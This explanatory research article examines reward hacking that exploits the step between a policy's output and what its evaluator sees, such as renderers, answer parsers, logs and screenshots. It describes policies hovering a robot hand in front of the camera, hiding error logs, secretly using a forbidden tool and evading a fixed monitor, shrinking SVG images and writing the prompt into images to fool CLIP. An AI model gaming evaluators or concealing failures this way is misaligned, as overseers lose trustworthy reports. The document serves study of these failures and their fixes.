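# Reward hacking through the transformation between what a policy produces and what an evaluator sees

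## What stands between a policy's output and its score?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task many times, an evaluator gives each attempt a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The evaluator may be a person, an ordinary program or another trained model. Researchers call the system being trained the policy. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) define a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability for each possible next action. For a language model, each action is a token (a word or piece of a word), and a finished answer is a long sequence of tokens.

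The score is rarely what the designers care about. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, lists some common substitutes: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests stands in for working code. Such a substitute is called a proxy reward. Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy reward without raising the quality the designers wanted, or while lowering it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a true objective that nobody can measure directly and a proxy that training can use, with the policy drifting towards outputs on which the two diverge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders.

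An evaluator often scores something other than what the policy produced. For example, it may score the drawing that a model's code produces, or only the last line of a three-page solution to an equation. We call the step between the output and the evaluator the intermediary, T. For an output y, the evaluator receives the view T(y) and the score is R(T(y)), whereas the intended quality, Q(y), is a property of the output itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) uses the same construction with different notation: a program y, its rendering R(y), and a score S(R(y), x) for how closely the rendering matches a target image x.

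When the policy acts in the world, y is a series of actions, and what matters is the state s that they produce. The evaluator receives some record of s. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write that record as an observation O(s) and study the effects of training when a human rater sees only O(s). In practice, T is usually several successive steps (draw the page, shrink the image, compress it), and no later step can recover information lost in an earlier one.

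### Five ordinary pipelines

The simplest case is code that is drawn as an image. SVG is a text format that describes a picture through commands such as "draw a circle here". In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write SVG code that reproduces a given picture. At each training step, the model made 64 attempts at each of 32 pictures, and a program called CairoSVG turned every attempt into a grid of pixels. One version of the reward rescaled the pixel values of the drawn and original images to zero mean and unit variance, subtracted their average squared difference from 1, and clipped the result to between −1 and 1. Training then favoured attempts that scored above the average of all attempts at the same picture.

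In this pipeline, T includes the rescaling as well as the rendering. The rescaling discards overall brightness and contrast, so a drawing and a uniformly paler copy of it get the same reward on this measure. Rodriguez and colleagues intended this because they cared more about structure than exposure. Another of their rewards reduces both images to outlines before comparing them, and so ignores most of the colour. Every useful transformation discards some information, which becomes a problem when that information matters to the task. One term in their reward bypasses the renderer and penalises overly long code directly.

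Mathematics training relies on an answer extracted from the model's text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find and check it. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such checker, which parses the answer that follows the reasoning into a string. The checker accepts the answer if the string equals the reference answer. If not, a further routine tests whether the two are mathematically equivalent. The reasoning itself is not part of the comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can change a model's score on the MATH benchmark by up to ten points.

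Speech and image models often produce tokens that mean nothing to a listener or viewer until a decoder turns them into sound or pixels. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025) reconstructs a speech waveform from the policy's output and passes it to an off-the-shelf speech recogniser. The reward combines the character error rate of the transcript with the probability that the recogniser assigns to the correct text. A flat voice and a lively one could produce equally accurate transcripts. *X-Omni* (2025) converts image tokens with a fixed diffusion decoder, a network that builds an image by removing noise in stages, and a reward function scores the resulting images. Part of the stated aim of this training is to make the policy produce tokens that the decoder handles well. Adapting a policy to its decoder can therefore be legitimate, which makes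 it harder to distinguish from exploitation.

Some outputs are too long for anyone to judge in full. Leike and colleagues imagined training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so a helper model, which is T here, extracts the plot, summarises how the characters develop, checks the spelling and assesses the prose. A person then scores the novel with that help. Leike and colleagues had not built this system, but they warned that if the assessment leaves out one aspect of the work, the model being trained may optimise that aspect in an arbitrary direction. The same arrangement appears whenever a model condenses the log of a long agent task for a reviewer.

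The remaining pipeline uses screenshots. *ReLook* (2025) trains a model to write web pages. A browser-like renderer takes screenshots of each page at several moments, and a model that can read images scores them. Screenshots capture much less of what matters when an agent operates a computer, because its work may consist of writing files, changing settings and sending messages, while each screenshot shows only what was on the screen at one instant. For example, a box reading "Saved" looks the same whether or not the file was written to disk.

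### Three ways the view can fail

Information loss occurs when T makes a good output and a bad one look the same. Suppose a teacher asks pupils to colour a map with blue rivers and red borders, then marks black-and-white photocopies. A pupil who swapped the colours gets full marks. In symbols, T(y₁) = T(y₂) although Q(y₁) > Q(y₂). The score depends only on the view, so R(T(y₁)) = R(T(y₂)), and a sharper teacher marking the same photocopies couldn't tell the two maps apart either.

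In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers by typing commands and can redirect error messages to /dev/null, which discards them on Unix-like systems. The log then shows no errors even if the installation failed. A person reading it cannot tell a hidden failure from an attempt that left the system untouched, and has to guess what the log omits when scoring the run. If people guess optimistically, training rewards hiding errors. A bug can also remove information before scoring. The *Skywork* team found that one widely available answer parser dropped the exponent from a boxed a². If the same parser also processes the reference answer, a and a² become the same answer.

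A policy-controlled setting is a parameter of the intermediary that the policy's own output determines. If contestants in a baking contest judged from photographs could choose the camera's distance, a baker with cracked icing could move the camera back to hide the cracks. The judges would see T_θ(y), where y is the cake and θ is the distance, and the contestant would supply both. The standard technical example is image size. An SVG file can declare its own width and height, so a policy that writes SVG also writes some of the renderer's instructions, and policies in real training runs have used this.

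An artefact is something the evaluator sees that the intermediary created, and that exists neither in the output nor in the world. Suppose an office accepts only stamped forms, and a smudge on its scanner's glass looks like a stamp. Anyone who lays an unstamped form at the right angle can get it accepted. Unlike information loss, which hides a defect, an artefact makes the output appear to have a merit it lacks, so an evaluator that carefully checks for a stamp will still find one.

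These failures combine. The baker who steps back uses a setting to cause information loss, since the cracks are too small to see from a distance. The failures still need separate names because their repairs differ. If the organisers fix the camera distance, contestants can no longer control that setting, but the icing remains invisible if the distance is fixed at twenty metres. Training also can't exploit every flaw. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive, meaning a wrong result that the checker accepts, exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A smudge that moved at random around the glass would let a few bad forms through, but nobody would learn to exploit it.

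### Bad views, bad judges and altered scores

Sometimes an evaluator sees a policy's output accurately but still scores it wrongly. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that compare mathematical answers. One of them treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. For numbers below 10,000, it rejected every answer that was off by one, but it accepted all such answers from 10,000 upwards. It accepted 10,001 as equal to 10,000 because of this tolerance, even though it had received every digit intact.

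A rough test for telling the two kinds of failure apart is whether a careful expert who saw the same view and took it at face value would also be fooled. If so, the problem is in T. If the expert would catch the error, the problem is in R. The test is less clear when, for example, only one line in a log of many thousands reveals the failure. Whether the problem is then in T or R depends on how much of the log an evaluator can fairly be expected to read.

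Reward tampering, in the narrow sense, means changing the stored score or the code that computes it, so that the score no longer depends on what the evaluator sees. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) distinguished this from the problem of partial views. Its example of a partial view is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and closes its eyes, and its example of tampering is a board-game player that alters the sensor that counts the score. The paper also notes that capping the maximum reward would not stop the robot from closing its eyes, since the robot needs only the ordinary reward for a clean room.

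Later writers drew this distinction differently. Leike and colleagues counted interference with the reward model's observations as tampering, alongside interference with its code. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. They write the observation as O(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ describes how that state produces the observation. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θ outside its intended range. In their toy example, an agent rewarded for diamonds in a goal area can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

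Their definition fits some policy-controlled settings, but it is unclear whether it fits others. If a format lets each file set its own image size, a policy that declares a ten-pixel image breaks no rule and alters no code. Whether it has tampered depends on whether ten pixels is within the intended range, and a designer who never thought about image size had no intended range. It therefore seems better to reserve "tampering" for changes to the score or the machinery that produces it, and to treat a misleading view as a separate fault even when the policy caused it. Gupta and Joshi divide answer checking along these lines, with separate entry points for extraction and configuration errors, errors by the checker or judge itself, and access that lets the policy alter the verifier. They add wrong reference answers as a further source. The division is useful in practice because improving the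 judge's judgement or securing the score won't help if the evaluator is looking at the wrong thing.

### The simulated hand of 2017

An early and much retold case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray on joint work with DeepMind's safety team. The method needed no hand-written reward function. A person watched two short video clips of a simulated agent and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function that best explained these choices, trained the policy on it, and selected further pairs for comparison where it was most uncertain. The method worked well on many tasks. A simulated body learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

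In another task, a robot hand had to grasp objects. Training produced a policy that put the hand between the camera and the object, where the hand only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. A video clip loses information about depth, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look like a hand closed around it. The raters' choices were reasonable given what they saw, but a reward function fitted to those choices would carry their mistake into every later attempt.

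OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth, and reported that this addressed the problem. The post shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often, since it doesn't report how many runs went wrong. It also doesn't measure how well the lines worked. Trained models now do much of this kind of rating. One of the reward models tested in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judges a robot's whole attempt from eight camera frames.

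## Why does training exploit what the evaluator cannot see?

Training uses only scores and doesn't need to differentiate through T. When a good output y and a bad output y′ share a view, they get the same score, so the scores don't favor y. In practice, training tends to move towards whichever of the tied outputs is easier to produce. If it left them in their original proportions, the tie wouldn't matter much.

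One reason is that a real attempt at a good outcome can visibly fail when an imitation would not. Lang and colleagues construct a small example with three outcomes: a good one, a worse one that looks identical, and a third that looks different. Suppose an action aimed at the good outcome leads to the third one time in ten, while an action aimed at the lookalike always succeeds. If the evaluator gives the two identical-looking outcomes a score of 1 and the third a score of 0, the real attempt averages 0.9 and the imitation averages 1, so training favors the imitation. If the evaluator instead scores the third outcome highest, training favors that outcome, so no pair of scores makes the real attempt score higher than both alternatives.

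Another reason is that one of the tied outputs may start out more common. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy that picks one outcome from a list and gradually shifts its probabilities to raise its average score. Write p for an outcome's probability and a for its advantage, meaning its score minus the current average. For any two outcomes i and j,

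d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If both outcomes have the same above-average score, the right-hand side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ), which is positive whenever i is more common than j. The more common outcome's lead therefore keeps growing. Sinha and colleagues found that GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each attempt with others at the same task, put most of its probability on one of four equally good destinations in a grid task.

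This second effect gives proper outputs the head start if a model already does a task properly more often than it fakes it. The danger is greater on hard tasks, where an untrained model rarely succeeds but can easily produce something that looks like success.

### From a tie to a hackable proxy

A tie does not yet count as reward hacking under the formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The reversed ranking that makes a proxy hackable is then a pair of policies, π and π′, with

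J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

The definition applies to a given environment and set of policies. It concerns only whether such a pair exists, not whether training would ever move from one to the other.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner prefers the second plan, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that omits only the kitchen is not hackable, as long as the robot must choose one of the eight fixed lists of rooms. Omitting one room never reverses the order of two lists, because that room is worth no more than any room the proxy counts.

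That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic every day, while another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten. The proxy ignores the kitchen, so it scores the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second 1.9. Occasionally skipping the attic is enough to make the proxy rank the two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves more generally that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally.

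Language models sample their tokens, so this result covers them, and almost any intermediary that hides something relevant to quality will produce a hackable proxy. But the set of all stochastic policies includes many that no training run would reach. The paper describes its definition as conservative and also proves that any finite set of policies allows some non-trivial unhackable pair. A designer can therefore infer very little from hackability about how much damage to expect. The damage depends on how common the bad outputs are at the start, how they score and how strongly training optimizes the score.

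### What a KL penalty does to real and apparent success

Designers often limit how far training can go with a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour π₀. Write R(y) as shorthand for the score R(T(y)). Training then tries to maximise

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where both sums run over all possible outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation introduces a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

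R(y) − β(log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. True quality appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose that at the start, 20% of a model's outputs are real successes, 10% are apparent successes (bad outputs that look like successes to the evaluator) and 70% are plain failures. The evaluator gives a score of 0.8 to anything that looks like a success and 0.2 to a plain failure, and β is 0.25.

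| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × multiplier | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 20% | 0.8 | 24.5 | 4.91 | 55% |
| Apparent success | 10% | 0.8 | 24.5 | 2.45 | 27.5% |
| Plain failure | 70% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.56 | 17.5% |

Real and apparent success both grow by a factor of about 2.75, while plain failures become less common. A team that measured real success independently would see it climb from 20% to 55% and could reasonably conclude that training was working, even though the share of bad outputs that pass inspection had nearly tripled. Luo and colleagues predicted this pattern and then observed it in robot policies.

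A stronger penalty slows the growth of both kinds of success. With β = 1, the shares are about 29%, 15% and 56%. Because tied outputs have equal multipliers, the penalty also preserves their starting ratio of two real successes to every apparent one. It limits the runaway lead that Sinha and colleagues describe, but it can't remove apparent successes that were there at the start.

The outlook is worse if the imitation looks slightly better than the real thing, so that apparent successes score 0.9 instead of 0.8. At β = 0.25, real success still rises, to about 48%, and apparent success reaches 36%. If the designers then weaken the penalty to β = 0.05, apparent success rises to 79% and real success falls back to 21%, barely above where it began. Someone who checked only the first policy would see an improvement and might weaken the penalty further. A real training run may never reach the optimum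 that the formula describes, so these numbers indicate the direction of change more than its size.

### A rater who sees only the log

The scores in that example were fixed in advance, but when people do the rating, their score for an ambiguous view depends on what they think produced it. Lang and colleagues model this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the general method behind the 2017 robot hand.

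Let s be the sequence of states in an attempt and G(s) its true return, the sum of the rewards along the way. The rater sees only the observations O(s), which may fit several sequences. The rater therefore holds a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which assigns each sequence s′ a probability of being the one that produced the observations. This belief can be any probability distribution, even an unreasonable one. The rater compares two attempts by their expected return under this belief, and picks the one with the higher expected return more reliably as the gap widens.

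The learning algorithm, however, assumes that the rater saw everything. With unlimited comparisons it recovers, up to a constant that makes no difference to training, the return as it looks to the human:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

Averaging G over a policy's attempts gives its true value J, and averaging G_obs gives its apparent value J_obs. RLHF maximises J_obs.

An attempt's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

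- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because people overrate it more.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference and a lower J. It gives people a more accurate impression, but at a price that isn't worth paying.

They illustrate the second with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and use the remaining time to plan the next steps. Spending the whole hour on last week's work would inform the adviser better but waste the meeting, because it would leave no time to plan.

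Their main theorem (Theorem 4.5) assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a truly best policy with a worse one that looks best, and shows that the worse policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error equals J_obs − J. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because its J_obs is higher and its J is lower. That policy must therefore have more overestimation than the truly best one, less underestimation, or both.

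The definitions do not mention intention, so a policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without any plan to deceive. The theorem sorts the damage into two kinds when the best-looking policy differs from the best policy, but does not establish how often this happens. It applies to RLHF and also to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward function, because both learn from the same comparisons.

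### Hiding errors pays, and so can proving innocence

Lang and colleagues apply the model to the assistant that installs graphics drivers and can discard its error messages. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1. The assistant can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation earns 10. A failed one lowers the reward by 5, and hiding the error message lowers it by a further r because users dislike concealment. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the message. The rater assigns probability p_hide to the hidden failure.

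The table works through two of their settings, both with r = 1.

| Setting | Policy after installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA succeeds 50% of the time; p_hide = 0.5 | Stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| | Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| CUDA succeeds 10% of the time; p_hide = 0.9 | Stop | 1 | −4.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
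| | Install CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Install CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −2.86 | 0.54 | 0 |

In the first setting, the best policy installs CUDA and logs any errors, but hiding the errors looks better to the rater. A logged failure has a total of −4, and the rater sees it as −4. A hidden failure has a total of −5, but the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant simply stopped, which would total 1, and so values the empty log at −2. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors. It selects open logging only if p_hide, the probability the rater assigns to an empty log hiding a failure, exceeds 5/(5 + r), which is about 83% here.

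In the second setting, suspicious raters also lead RLHF to the wrong policy. CUDA will almost certainly fail to install, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. But stopping leaves an empty log, which a suspicious rater interprets as a concealed failure. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts the installation with full logging, a behavior called overjustification, because the rater prefers an honest record of failure to an empty log. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of p_hide leads RLHF to the right policy, because raters reward concealment if they are trusting and overjustification if they are suspicious. Telling raters to be more sceptical would just replace one failure with the other.

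In a companion example, an assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log reports only errors, so it looks the same whether the assistant installed NumPy successfully or never tried. If raters assume success, the assistant learns to skip the installation, but if they assume it never tried, it learns to produce a long, detailed log that they would rather not read.

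Lang and colleagues ran both examples with a simulated rater. They fitted a reward function to the rater's choices in 28 pairs of attempts, then computed the best policy for it exactly. As they varied the penalty and the rater's belief, the policy in the first example switched behaviour precisely where the formula predicted, and the policy in the second did so in all but four cases. This confirms the arithmetic in a world with a handful of states, but it isn't evidence of how often a language model would find such a trick by itself.

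### A test with language models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, looked for the same effect in three small language models that answered questions by searching. The models had access to a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. The reward depended on task success and not on how the model achieved it, so a correct answer earned the same score whether it came from searching or from the forbidden tool.

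Before training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. After reinforcement learning, they used it on 99.7% to 100%, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. Answers taken from the tool scored the same as answers found without it but were easier to produce, so training almost completely removed the alternative. The trained models passed off the tool's results as ordinary web search in only 5% to 15% of cases. The evaluator never saw the tool calls, so the models had little to gain from hiding them.

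Li and colleagues planted the shortcut, so the experiment measures what training does with an easy exploit, not how common such exploits are. They also write that training pushed deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks, but their figures don't support this. In a role-playing task, where an agent could admit or conceal a mistake, deception rose from 88% to 93% in one model but fell from 81% to 77% in another and from 69% to 31% in the third.

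They then gave a second model, the monitor, the full record of each attempt and penalised the agent for any deception that the monitor could document. When the monitor stayed fixed during training, forbidden-tool use remained at 100% and 99.7% in two of the models and fell to 37% in the third. Li and colleagues explain that the agent keeps trying different wordings until one gets past the monitor, and training then reinforces that wording. When they trained the monitor alongside the agent, forbidden-tool use dropped to zero in all three models, and correct answers without the tool rose to between 38% and 47%. Access to the full record removed the tie, but only the monitor trained alongside the agent used that record reliably.

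### Could a better-informed rater close the gap?

The argument so far depends on raters not knowing how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, then J_obs = J, so there is no gap. In the earlier example, a rater who knew that the assistant always hides its errors would read every empty log as a failure worth −5. Since the assistant succeeds 50% of the time, its apparent value would be the average of 11 and −5, which is 3, the true value. Such a rater could even judge the policy correctly without looking at any logs, by working out what it would do.

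Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, so the rater would have to track every change. The result also concerns a policy's average, while an individual hidden failure still gets the same score as any other attempt with the same log. A training method that scores attempts one by one and treats each score as fixed therefore has no signal that separates them.

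A more practical hope is to keep the imperfect rater and correct the algorithm. If the designers know what raters see and believe, the algorithm could treat a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with the robot hand that hovered in front of an object. If the designers know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the object, they can credit the approval to grasping rather than hovering.

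Lang and colleagues show that this correction may not identify the true return, even with unlimited data and a perfect model of the rater, because several returns can fit the same ratings. A change to the return doesn't affect the ratings if, for every possible view, it averages to zero under the rater's beliefs. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had switched on error hiding. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, a designer could add 100 to the value of one and subtract 100 from the other without changing any ratings. A policy trained on the altered values might still hide its errors. In the NumPy example, the ratings determine the return completely.

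In simulations across four settings, ordinary RLHF selected the wrong policy every time, while the corrected version selected the right one in three. The corrected version failed in a CUDA setting where the ambiguity remained. One of its three successes was also in a CUDA setting with remaining ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. They also show that without the ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

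Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of states, so Lang and Forré replace those sequences with features, such as "the object was grasped" or "the code is correct". In their version, the ambiguity disappears if the linear span of the rater's beliefs across the available views includes every combination of features the environment allows. They suggest using large pretrained models to approximate the features people have in mind. The work is theoretical, and they do not test this proposal.

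Evaluators who could see everything at the time of rating would still make some mistakes. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes hidden information from misprediction, in which people misjudge how an interaction will affect them later. For example, a customer may read all of an assistant's advice and approve of it, then discover its drawbacks only after acting on it.

### When an assistant should alter the view

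*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that interference with what people see is not always a sign of reward hacking. The paper studies an assistant and a person who share a goal, though at first only the person knows exactly what it is. An action interferes with observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but left the person better informed.

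In one example, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only some are compatible with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant knows which. It can't send a message, but it can remove entries from the list, so its best option is to remove the incompatible versions. The person then takes the list at face value, picks any version on it, and the installation works. The removal destroys information when considered as a single action, but as a policy that the person understands, it adds information because the shortened list shows which versions are compatible.

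Emmons and colleagues prove that some situations require interference of the first kind, which is judged action by action. They also prove that some optimal solution always avoids interference at the level of the whole policy. If the assistant can send unlimited free messages that the person understands, it doesn't need to interfere to pass on what it knows. They expect the issue to persist in practice because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

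People's tendency to make mistakes can create another incentive to withhold information. Suppose someone must choose between two command options, one worthless and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual page reveals the exact value, while a short summary reveals only which option is better. In the model of human error that Emmons and colleagues use, people choose correctly more often when more is at stake. With the manual, they often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1. With the summary, they always face an expected difference of 4. At one setting of the model, withholding the exact value slightly raises the average payoff, from about 3.86 with the manual to about 3.93 with the summary.

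These results don't justify an assistant discarding error messages. In the games that Emmons and colleagues study, the person acts on what they see and both parties receive the same payoff, so misleading the person hurts the assistant equally. In another of their examples, an assistant finds that logging has been switched off on a remote machine. It can install CUDA silently, with a 50% chance of success, or switch logging back on first. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the person should decline and get nothing. With one, they can run the experiment only when CUDA works, for an average gain of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging back on. Under RLHF, however, the policy's reward depends only on the rating, so it doesn't fall if someone later makes a bad decision because they relied on a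 misleadingly clean log.

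## How have policies exploited the renderers that draw their output?

The assistant that hides its error messages exists only in a small mathematical model, but policies in real training runs have found similar gaps in renderers. Rodriguez and colleagues describe two that their SVG-writing models exploited. They first trained general vision-language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters to imitate 1.7 million existing SVG files. The models learned to write valid SVG but never saw their own code drawn. Reinforcement learning then gave them that feedback over 500 steps and about 16,000 detailed pictures. The reported runs used no KL penalty because the reward rose further without one.

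### A picture one pixel wide

An SVG file can include a viewBox, four numbers that give the corner, width and height of the drawing's coordinate window. These numbers set the drawing's units and proportions but not its resolution, so a renderer can draw a detailed map at any size even if the map's window is one unit wide and its coordinates are fractions of a unit. The training pipeline at first used the viewBox to choose the size of the rendered image. The policy learned to declare a window of one unit by one, which made the rendered image extremely small. The pipeline then shrank the original picture to match, so both images had lost most of their information by the time it compared them.

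If a pipeline shrinks images before comparing them, a plain grey image can score as well as a correct one. Suppose the target is a checkerboard of four pixels with values 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A policy that can't reproduce the pattern outputs grey, 0.5 everywhere. At full size, every pixel is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. If the pipeline averages each image down to one pixel, the target becomes (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. The grey image also becomes 0.5, so the error is 0.

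| Policy's answer | Error at full size | Error after averaging to one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Plain grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Colours swapped (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Swapping the colours is the worst possible answer at full size, but at one pixel it ties with an exact copy.

The checkerboard is an extreme case of a general rule. Take any block of pixels that shrinking merges into one, and let d be the difference between the drawing and the target at each pixel. Then

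mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

A comparison at full size includes both terms on the right, while a comparison of the shrunken images includes only (mean of d)². Because variance is never negative, shrinking by averaging can lower the squared error but never raise it. With a plain squared-error reward, a policy would therefore never lose reward by shrinking the images, whatever the picture or the quality of its drawing. This consistency makes the habit easy for training to find and reinforce.

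The real reward rescaled both images' pixel values before comparing them, so the rule doesn't hold exactly. In the checkerboard example, rescaling makes the incentive larger. The target becomes −1, 1, 1, −1 and the grey answer becomes 0 everywhere, so the average squared difference is 1 and the reward is 1 − 1 = 0. With a single pixel, both images become 0 (as long as the code guards against dividing by zero), and the reward reaches its maximum of 1.

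This exploit relies on both a setting that the policy controls and a loss of information. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed it by rendering every attempt at the input image's size and aspect ratio, regardless of the viewBox. They don't report how many attempts used the exploit or how much it inflated the reward.

The same project had a problem, unrelated to the renderer, with its reward for short code. The formula gave the maximum reward to any file at most half as long as the reference file, so it didn't discourage further shrinking. In some runs the policy wrote shorter and shorter files until its output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues cut the weight of this reward to 0.1 early in training and then raised it gradually.

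The finished method improved the drawings by most measures. On a set of difficult test pictures, reinforcement learning cut the 7-billion-parameter model's squared error from 8.60 to 4.01. Structural similarity, a measure of how well local patterns match, rose from 79.4 to 89.2, though the reward did not include it. But it fell on emoji, fonts and icons, which were absent from the training data. On emoji it fell from 81.9 to 73.9, although the paper's text describes improvement on every measure for emoji and fonts. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the drop on icons to thin black lines, where a slight misalignment changes many pixels. Mild overfitting to the reward could produce the same pattern, and the reported results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

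### The prompt written into the picture

Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 8 billion parameters to draw pictures from written descriptions. There was no original picture to compare with, so part of the reward came from CLIP, a model that measures how closely an image matches a piece of text. The policy learned to use SVG's text element to write the prompt into the picture, and CLIP rated these images as close matches. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the behaviour as common but give no rate.

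Here the renderer worked correctly. A rough test of whether the evaluator is at fault is whether a careful expert would also be fooled. A person looking at the same image would see a caption where a drawing should be, so by this test the fault lay in the evaluator. Their main fix still changed the intermediary, by removing text elements before drawing. They also made the reward less dependent on CLIP by adding a much larger vision-language model.

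Removing text blocks the exploit but deliberately discards information. If someone asks for a shop sign or a labelled diagram, the evaluator can no longer tell correct lettering from incorrect. A policy might also get around the removal by drawing letters as ordinary curves, which are harder to recognise in code. The larger judge avoids both problems, provided it can tell a picture of a thing from the thing's name.

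### Games that looked good in screenshots

Misleading renderings were a problem for designers before language models wrote graphics code. DreamFusion, a text-to-3D method that researchers at Google and UC Berkeley published in 2022, adjusted a 3D scene until its renderings matched a text prompt according to an image model. A flat surface with the object painted on it could pass this check despite having the wrong shape. The researchers therefore rendered some views without colour under randomly placed lights, so that only real shape could produce a convincing image. DreamFusion optimised one scene at a time and trained no policy, but the problem was similar because a painted surface was easier to produce than the right shape.

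Interactive web pages offer a similar shortcut. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that turn a teacher's brief into a slide or a web page, such as a physics simulation or an educational game. In the early training runs, every part of the web-page reward used still renderings. Vision-language models rated the page's appearance and content, and other checks compared screenshots at different screen widths. These images could not show whether a start button worked.

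The problem appeared when the team tried to improve games by training on more of them under this reward, which made them worse. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter model, games made up a third of the training batch, the largest share of any page type. The game score fell by 12.1 points, while scores rose for the other page types the team had emphasised. An earlier run with few games had left the game score unchanged.

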